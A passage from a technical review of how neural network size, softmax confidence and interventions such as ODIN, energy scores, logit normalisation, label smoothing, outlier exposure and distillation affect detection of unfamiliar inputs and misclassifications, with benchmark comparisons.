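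A score based on the cosine similarity between a text's features and those of familiar examples does not depend on the class names. It reached at least 99% in all the far tests. On banking requests it rose from 89% with the smallest model to 96% with the largest, and on travel requests it rose from 89% to 98%. The larger models' features therefore distinguished these requests better, although this score also had an advantage over MSP because it used familiar examples.

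Fine-tuning teaches the model which labels to produce. After Liu and colleagues fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter model on all the familiar training examples, its AUROC with MSP rose to between 94% and 96% on all four tasks. On banking requests it reached 93.6%, compared with 67.0% for a fine-tuned RoBERTa, a far smaller model. The larger model again did better, but the two also differ in architecture, pretraining and fine-tuning method.

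Even at a fixed model size, detection depended on how the model produced its labels. Liu and colleagues compared two ways of fine-tuning LLaMA: training it to write the class name, and replacing its vocabulary output with a new classification layer. With film reviews as the familiar data, every detection score did better when the model wrote the class name, and the model overfitted less. Longer fine-tuning could still worsen detection, especially for scores computed from the logits.

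Liu and colleagues fine-tuned only the smallest LLaMA in these experiments, so the results don't show whether the decline on film reviews would persist in larger models that had learned the task. A follow-up paper, *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector* (2024), fine-tuned Llama models with 7 and 13 billion parameters but focused on scores based on the likelihood of the whole text rather than the probabilities of class labels.

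## Interventions: rescaling, replacing or retraining the confidence score

If sharp outputs harm detection, softening them should improve it, and large networks should gain the most because their outputs are supposedly the sharpest. Researchers have changed confidence by rescaling a trained network's logits, replacing MSP with another score, and altering the training. Few of these experiments compare networks of different sizes, but they show how changing confidence affects detection when network size is fixed.

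### Softening a finished network

The largest test, a survey of 523 ImageNet classifiers by Galil and colleagues, covers only familiar data. They fitted a temperature to each network and used AUROC to measure how well MSP separated the network's correct predictions from its errors. Temperature scaling usually improved the AUROC, but networks with fitted temperatures above 1 tended to get worse. The networks that improved tended to have temperatures below 1, which sharpen the output.

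A fitted temperature above 1 usually means that the network was overconfident. Softening therefore tended to harm the ranking in the networks that the popular belief predicts would benefit most. Good calibration was also an unreliable sign of good ranking. Across the survey, networks with a lower ECE tended to have a higher AUROC (a correlation of −0.44), but among 28 XCiT transformers, those with a lower ECE tended to have a lower AUROC (0.76).

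A temperature sweep in *Cross-Entropy Is Load-Bearing* shows the effect in more detail. It used ten small networks, each with 2.1 million parameters, trained on CIFAR-10. The confidence score was the difference between the two highest probabilities, which is closely related to MSP. The AUROC again measures how well the score separates correct from incorrect predictions on familiar images.

| Temperature | Average length of the logit vector | AUROC |
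|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.5 | 84.1% |
| 2 | 5.8 | 83.0% |
| 5 | 2.3 | 80.5% |
| 10 | 1.2 | 79.3% |
| 15 | 0.8 | 78.9% |
| 30 | 0.4 | 78.4% |

The networks' features and predictions were the same in every row, so softening alone cost almost 6 points. The decline levels off because, at high temperatures, the difference between the two highest probabilities is approximately

$$p_1 - p_2 \approx \frac{z_1 - z_2}{K\,T},$$

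where $z_1$ and $z_2$ are the two highest logits. Inputs then rank by the gap between those logits, and raising the temperature further does not change their order.

### The two parts of ODIN

ODIN, which Liang, Li and Srikant introduced in 2017, is the best-known attempt to improve the detection of unfamiliar inputs by softening the softmax output. It divides the logits by a temperature, often as high as 1,000, and slightly alters the input before computing the maximum softmax probability (MSP). On a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10, with the threshold set to accept 95% of familiar images, ODIN cut the share of unfamiliar images accepted from 34.7% to 4.3%.

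A temperature of 1,000 does far more than correct overconfidence. With K classes and an average logit of $\bar z$,

$$\text{MSP}_T \approx \frac{1}{K}\left(1 + \frac{z_{\max} - \bar z}{T}\right)$$

at high temperatures. If the top logit in a ten-class network is 10 above the average, its MSP is only about 0.101. Such a number is useless as a probability, but the scores still rank inputs by how far the top logit stands above the average one.

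The change to the input is

$$x' = x + \varepsilon\,\text{sign}\bigl(\nabla_x \log \text{MSP}_T(x)\bigr),$$

which moves every pixel by a small amount ε in the direction that increases confidence. Its effect is easiest to isolate with two classes, where temperature cannot change the ranking. The margin m then grows by approximately

$$\varepsilon\,\lVert\nabla_x m\rVert_1,$$

or ε times the sum of the absolute slopes of the margin over all pixels. Suppose a familiar image has a margin of 3.0 and slopes that add up to 1,000, and an unfamiliar one has a margin of 3.5 and slopes that add up to 200. With ε = 0.0014, the margins become 4.4 and 3.8, so the familiar image now scores higher.

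ODIN's input perturbation raises the network's confidence on every input. This helps detection if confidence rises more for familiar inputs than for unfamiliar ones, as Liang and colleagues argued it usually does. An improvement from ODIN is therefore not necessarily evidence that softer outputs help.

Galil and colleagues used much milder settings in their survey of new-class detection, with a temperature of 2 and an ε of 0.00001. They chose these by testing several values on seven networks. ODIN did better than MSP for most of the 525 classifiers but worse for some. For ViT-L/32-384, a large vision transformer, ODIN raised AUROC by 0.4% on the easiest group of new classes and by 9% on the hardest.

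The survey didn't test ODIN's temperature and input perturbation separately. Its perturbation size, ε, was 140 times smaller than the smallest Krumpl and colleagues tried in their benchmark, so the temperature probably accounts for most of the improvement. If so, mild softening helps many networks detect new classes, as the belief predicts, even though it tends to make correct predictions harder to tell from errors. The survey covers networks of many sizes but doesn't report whether large ones gained more. The original ODIN experiments compared a few architectures, not a range of sizes.

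### The maximum logit and the energy score

The maximum-logit and energy scores from the width experiments do without softmax altogether. Their formulas are

$$S_{\max}(x) = \max_k z_k, \qquad S_{\text{energy}}(x) = \log \sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{z_k}.$$

In physics a low energy marks a likely state, so the energy itself is minus this sum, and researchers reverse the sign to get a score that is high for familiar inputs. The energy score exceeds the maximum logit by at most log K. The two are linked to MSP by

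$$\log \text{MSP}(x) = S_{\max}(x) - S_{\text{energy}}(x).$$

Raising both scores by the same amount therefore leaves MSP unchanged. The table shows this for the two examples from the beginning, the cat and the aeroplane with uniformly low logits, and for two other inputs.

| Input | Logits | MSP | Maximum logit | Energy score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 4, 2, 0 | 0.867 | 4 | 4.14 |
| Aeroplane | −3, −5, −7 | 0.867 | −3 | −2.86 |
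| C | 4, 2, −6 | 0.881 | 4 | 4.13 |
| D | 2.4, −1.2, −1.2 | 0.948 | 2.4 | 2.45 |

MSP cannot distinguish the cat from the aeroplane, but both of the other scores can. Ordinary training makes such a case unlikely, however, because it keeps the average logit close to zero on familiar and unfamiliar inputs alike. The derivative of the cross-entropy with respect to logit k is $p_k - 1$ for the true class and $p_k$ for every other class, so the derivatives sum to zero across the classes. Gradient descent therefore leaves the average of the classes' output weights unchanged, and weight decay shrinks that average. With some optimisers, the updates cancel only approximately.

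Inputs C and D are more realistic because their logits average zero. MSP ranks D higher because no other class has a logit close to that of D's top class. The maximum logit ranks C higher because C's top class is further above the average. The maximum logit ranks them correctly if C is familiar and D is unfamiliar, and MSP does if the reverse is true.

When the average logit is near zero, replacing MSP with the maximum logit has almost the same effect on how inputs are ranked as raising the temperature very high. In practice, softmax at a temperature of 1 therefore mostly loses information about classes whose logits are far below the maximum, because they barely affect MSP.

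### Which networks gain from dropping softmax

Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues proposed the maximum logit as a confidence score in *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings*. According to the summary in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, 2025), the maximum logit often performs about as well as the maximum softmax probability (MSP) on small datasets such as CIFAR-10 but can be substantially better on ImageNet.

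One possible explanation is the number of classes. ImageNet has many similar classes, such as breeds of dog. If a familiar photograph fits five breeds equally well, its MSP is at most 0.2, even if it clearly shows a dog, but all five logits can still be high. The MSP is then too low on a familiar image, which is a different problem from overconfidence on an unfamiliar one.

Weitang Liu and colleagues introduced the energy score in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (2020). On a wide residual network trained on CIFAR-10, the average share of unfamiliar images that passed the 95% threshold was 18 percentage points lower with the energy score than with MSP. The comparison covered only one network size.

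Galil and colleagues surveyed a much larger collection of networks and found that the maximum logit was worse than MSP for most of them. Vision transformers were the main exception. Using the maximum logit instead of MSP improved ViT-L/32-384 by 10.6%, and its maximum logit was the best detector in the survey. Galil and colleagues selected new test classes for each combination of network and score, so these comparisons don't use identical images.

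The results suggest that slight softening helps most networks but heavy softening hurts them. The entropy of the softmax output, which also takes all the classes into account, did slightly better than MSP at most levels of difficulty, but not at three of the four hardest.

CLIP provides evidence that softmax itself can harm detection. The best version of CLIP detected new classes better than 96% of the other networks in Galil and colleagues' survey when its score was the image's similarity to the closest class name. Applying softmax, adding a trained linear classifier or doing both made CLIP much better at separating its correct predictions from its errors but only mediocre at detecting new classes. Galil and colleagues suspect that softmax's scaling disrupts the ranking of familiar and unfamiliar images.

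Ben Ammar and colleagues provide a rare measurement of the effect of dropping softmax at more than one network width. As width increased, the maximum logit fell further behind MSP in the convolutional network but overtook it in the vision transformer. This suggests that sharp softmax outputs are not the main problem in large networks, because if they were, removing softmax should have helped the widest network in both architectures.

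### Training with smaller logits

Logit normalisation acts on the cause that theory suggests, the growth of the logits during training. Wei and colleagues, who proposed it in 2022, divide each logit vector by its length and by a constant τ before computing the cross-entropy:

$$\ell = -\log \frac{e^{z_y/(\tau\lVert z\rVert)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j/(\tau\lVert z\rVert)}}.$$

The cat's logit vector of 4, 2 and 0 has a length of 4.47, so the normalised logits are 0.894, 0.447 and 0. Doubling the logits also doubles the length, so the normalised values stay the same. The network can therefore no longer reduce its loss by scaling up the logits of an input it already classifies correctly. It has to change the vector's direction, for example by raising the true class's logit relative to the others.

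The method removes the incentive to lengthen the logit vector, but the outputs used in the loss can still be very sharp when τ is small. With three classes, τ = 1 limits the probability to at most 0.63, while τ = 0.04 increases the gap between the cat's two highest logits to 11.2 and raises the probability above 0.9999.

Wei and colleagues reported that logit normalisation lowered the average share of unfamiliar images passing the 95% threshold by up to 42.3 points. This is some of the best evidence that ordinary logit growth harms detection. But retraining also changes the features and the directions of the logits, so the gain may not come from smaller logits. Wei and colleagues tested several architectures but did not vary network size systematically, so their results don't show whether large networks gain more.

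An experiment in *Cross-Entropy Is Load-Bearing* separates the size of the logits from the training that produces it, though only for familiar data. Besides the networks in the temperature sweep, the study trained ten networks with squared-error loss. Their logit vectors had an average length of 0.78, compared with 11.5 under cross-entropy. Their accuracy and their AUROC for separating correct from incorrect predictions (83.6%) were about the same as with cross-entropy.

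When a temperature of about 15 shrank the cross-entropy networks' logits to the same length, their AUROC was only 78.9%, almost 5 points below that of the other networks. The arrangement of the logits therefore matters more here than their size. All the networks had the same architecture and, unusually, were trained by predictive coding, an alternative to standard backpropagation.

In the benchmark by Krumpl and colleagues, smaller differences between logits accompanied worse detection. Adversarial training, which uses deliberately misleading images, reduced these differences in their ResNet-50s and lowered both accuracy and average AUROC. The heavy regularisation that narrowed the range of their maximum logits also accompanied slightly lower AUROC. Both kinds of training change much besides the logits, but neither result is what one would expect if reducing confidence were enough to restore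 detection.

### Label smoothing

With label smoothing, lower confidence can come with a worse ranking of inputs by confidence. For K classes and a smoothing strength of α, the target is $1-\alpha+\alpha/K$ for the true class and $\alpha/K$ for every other class.

Now consider the network's top logit. If the prediction is correct, smoothing adds $\alpha(1-1/K)$ to the derivative of the loss with respect to that logit, so gradient descent pushes it down more strongly. If the prediction is wrong, smoothing subtracts $\alpha/K$, which slightly weakens the downward push. When the prediction is correct with probability q, the average extra push is

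$$\alpha\left(q - \frac{1}{K}\right).$$

With ten classes and α = 0.1, the extra downward push that label smoothing puts on the top logit is 0.085 for an image that the network gets right 95% of the time, but only 0.03 for one that it gets right 40% of the time. Smoothing therefore suppresses the top logit most on the images where high confidence is most justified.

In *Towards Understanding Why Label Smoothing Degrades Selective Classification and How to Fix It*, Xia, Laurent and colleagues (2024) found that label smoothing consistently made it harder to separate correct predictions from errors across several large-scale tasks and architectures. Normalising the logits after training recovered much of the lost performance. Their results concern ranking on familiar data, and their comparison of architectures did not isolate the effect of network size.

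Adding label smoothing to reduce a large network's overconfidence may improve its calibration but weaken its ranking of inputs by confidence. Fitting a temperature afterwards does not reliably correct the weaker ranking, because the effect of smoothing varies between inputs, while a temperature rescales the logits of every input by the same factor.

### Training on outliers

Outlier training lowers confidence only where it should be low. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich popularised the approach in 2018 under the name outlier exposure. The network sees its usual labelled images together with images from outside its classes, and it minimises

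$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{familiar}}\left[-\log p_y\right] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{outliers}}\left[-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log p_k\right].$$

The second term is lowest when all classes have equal probability. If an animal classifier gives an aeroplane probabilities of 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016, the term is 2.14, compared with 1.10 for equal probabilities. The network can reduce this term by learning features that distinguish aeroplanes from animals. Changing the temperature cannot add such features.

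In Hein and colleagues' experiment, training on noise greatly improved the detection of house numbers but not of CIFAR-100 images. This suggests that the benefit depends on how well the training outliers represent the unfamiliar inputs the detector later receives. The network kept the same size and architecture, so the experiment shows that confidence on unfamiliar inputs can fall a great deal without a reduction in capacity. It doesn't show whether a larger network would need more outliers or benefit more from them.

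### Ensembles and dropout

An ensemble averages the probabilities of several separately trained networks. Averaging lowers confidence only on inputs where the networks disagree, and it does so even if each network puts most of its probability on one class.

Ensembling works only if the members make different mistakes, which may not have been true of the ResNet-50 ensembles that Lu and colleagues tested on ImageNet-O. All the members were the same size, so the experiment can't show whether ensembles help large networks more than small ones.

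Monte Carlo dropout imitates an ensemble with a single network by repeating the prediction with different units randomly switched off. Galil and colleagues averaged 30 such predictions and scored each image by the entropy of the average. This detected new classes better than MSP did, especially the easier ones. But most of the gain came from using entropy, since the entropy of one ordinary prediction worked almost as well.

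Galil and colleagues' other survey found that the same method consistently lowered the AUROC for separating correct predictions from errors on familiar images. A method that helps detect new classes can therefore make a network's errors on familiar ones harder to detect. Neither survey reports how the effect of dropout varies with network size.

### Distillation

In knowledge distillation, a student network learns to reproduce the output probabilities of a teacher network. For a photograph that could show a husky or a wolf, the teacher might assign 0.6 to husky and 0.4 to wolf, while for a clear photograph of a cat it might assign 0.99 to cat. The student can match these probabilities with finite logits, as in label smoothing, but in distillation the targets differ between clear and ambiguous images.

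Galil and colleagues compared pairs of networks that differed only in whether they were trained with distillation. At most levels of difficulty above severity 3, distillation improved new-class detection more than adversarial training or pretraining on ImageNet-21k did.

In Galil and colleagues' survey, which tested networks on familiar data, distillation also improved ECE and the separation of correct predictions from errors more than any other training method. The improvement was large even where the teacher did much worse than the student on both measures, so the student was not simply copying good uncertainty estimates. In one set of comparisons, students made by pruning (removing part of) the teacher network outperformed the full networks.

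The students differed from their teachers in training as well as size, so that result may not be due to their smaller size. The matched pairs show that distillation can improve a network without making it smaller. Galil and colleagues leave open why distillation works so well, and they do not report the gains separately for small and large networks.

### How MSP compares in recent benchmarks

MSP's rank in a benchmark depends on whether the familiar inputs include ones the classifier gets wrong. Krumpl and colleagues compared 21 scores on their 56 ResNet-50s and reported detailed results for MSP, KNN and GRAM. KNN measures the distance from an image's features to those of nearby training images, and GRAM uses statistics of the features in many layers.

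| Score | AUROC, correct predictions against errors | AUROC, correctly classified against unfamiliar | AUROC, misclassified against unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 84.8% | 90.7% | 67.7% |
| KNN | 63.2% | 89.1% | 84.0% |
| GRAM | 50.0% | 89.7% | 89.7% |

MSP was slightly better than the other two at distinguishing correctly classified images from unfamiliar ones. Its weakness was with familiar images that the network misclassified. Low scores on these images count as false alarms in new-class detection but help with failure detection.

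If the figures in the last two columns stayed constant as accuracy rose, MSP would overtake KNN at about 91% accuracy and GRAM at about 95%. A larger, more accurate network could therefore reduce MSP's main disadvantage, but this is only an extrapolation, because all 56 networks are the same size.

Across all 21 scores, MSP and temperature scaling were among the lower-ranked on average. SCALE, which adjusts the network's internal activations, had the best average rank, at 5.2, followed by GRAM at 6.5. Temperature scaling's low rank is further evidence that correcting confidence on familiar data does little to improve detection of unfamiliar inputs.

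Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier compared 22 scores on a 13-layer convolutional network and a fine-tuned vision transformer, using CIFAR-sized images and photographs from TinyImageNet as familiar data. They grouped the unfamiliar datasets as near, mid or far by their distance from the familiar data in CLIP's feature space. Their detection tests excluded misclassified familiar images, which are the ones MSP is worst at separating from unfamiliar images.

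Even so, other scores usually performed best. On the convolutional network, the maximum logit and energy were strongest for datasets similar to the familiar data, and scores based on feature geometry became more competitive for less similar datasets. On the transformer, the best scores often measured how poorly an image's features fitted the main directions of variation in the familiar data. But MSP and similar probability scores were the best at finding misclassified familiar images on both networks. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier also cite a medical-imaging benchmark in which no score beat MSP across all sources of failure.

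They then tried to predict a shortlist of suitable scores for a network from its degree of neural collapse. Predictions learned on the 13-layer network worked well on an 18-layer ResNet, but on 47 ImageNet networks a random shortlist of the same length did about as well. They also cite Harun and colleagues, who varied the degree of collapse during training and found that stronger collapse improved detection but made the features less useful for new data. These experiments are more direct evidence than the width experiments that better-arranged features can improve detection.

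These benchmarks don't identify a replacement for MSP that works on every network. In Krumpl and colleagues' analysis, the combination of network and score explained 21% of the variation in AUROC, far more than either the network or the score alone. A score that performs well on a conventionally trained ResNet-50 may therefore do poorly on another ResNet-50 of the same size.
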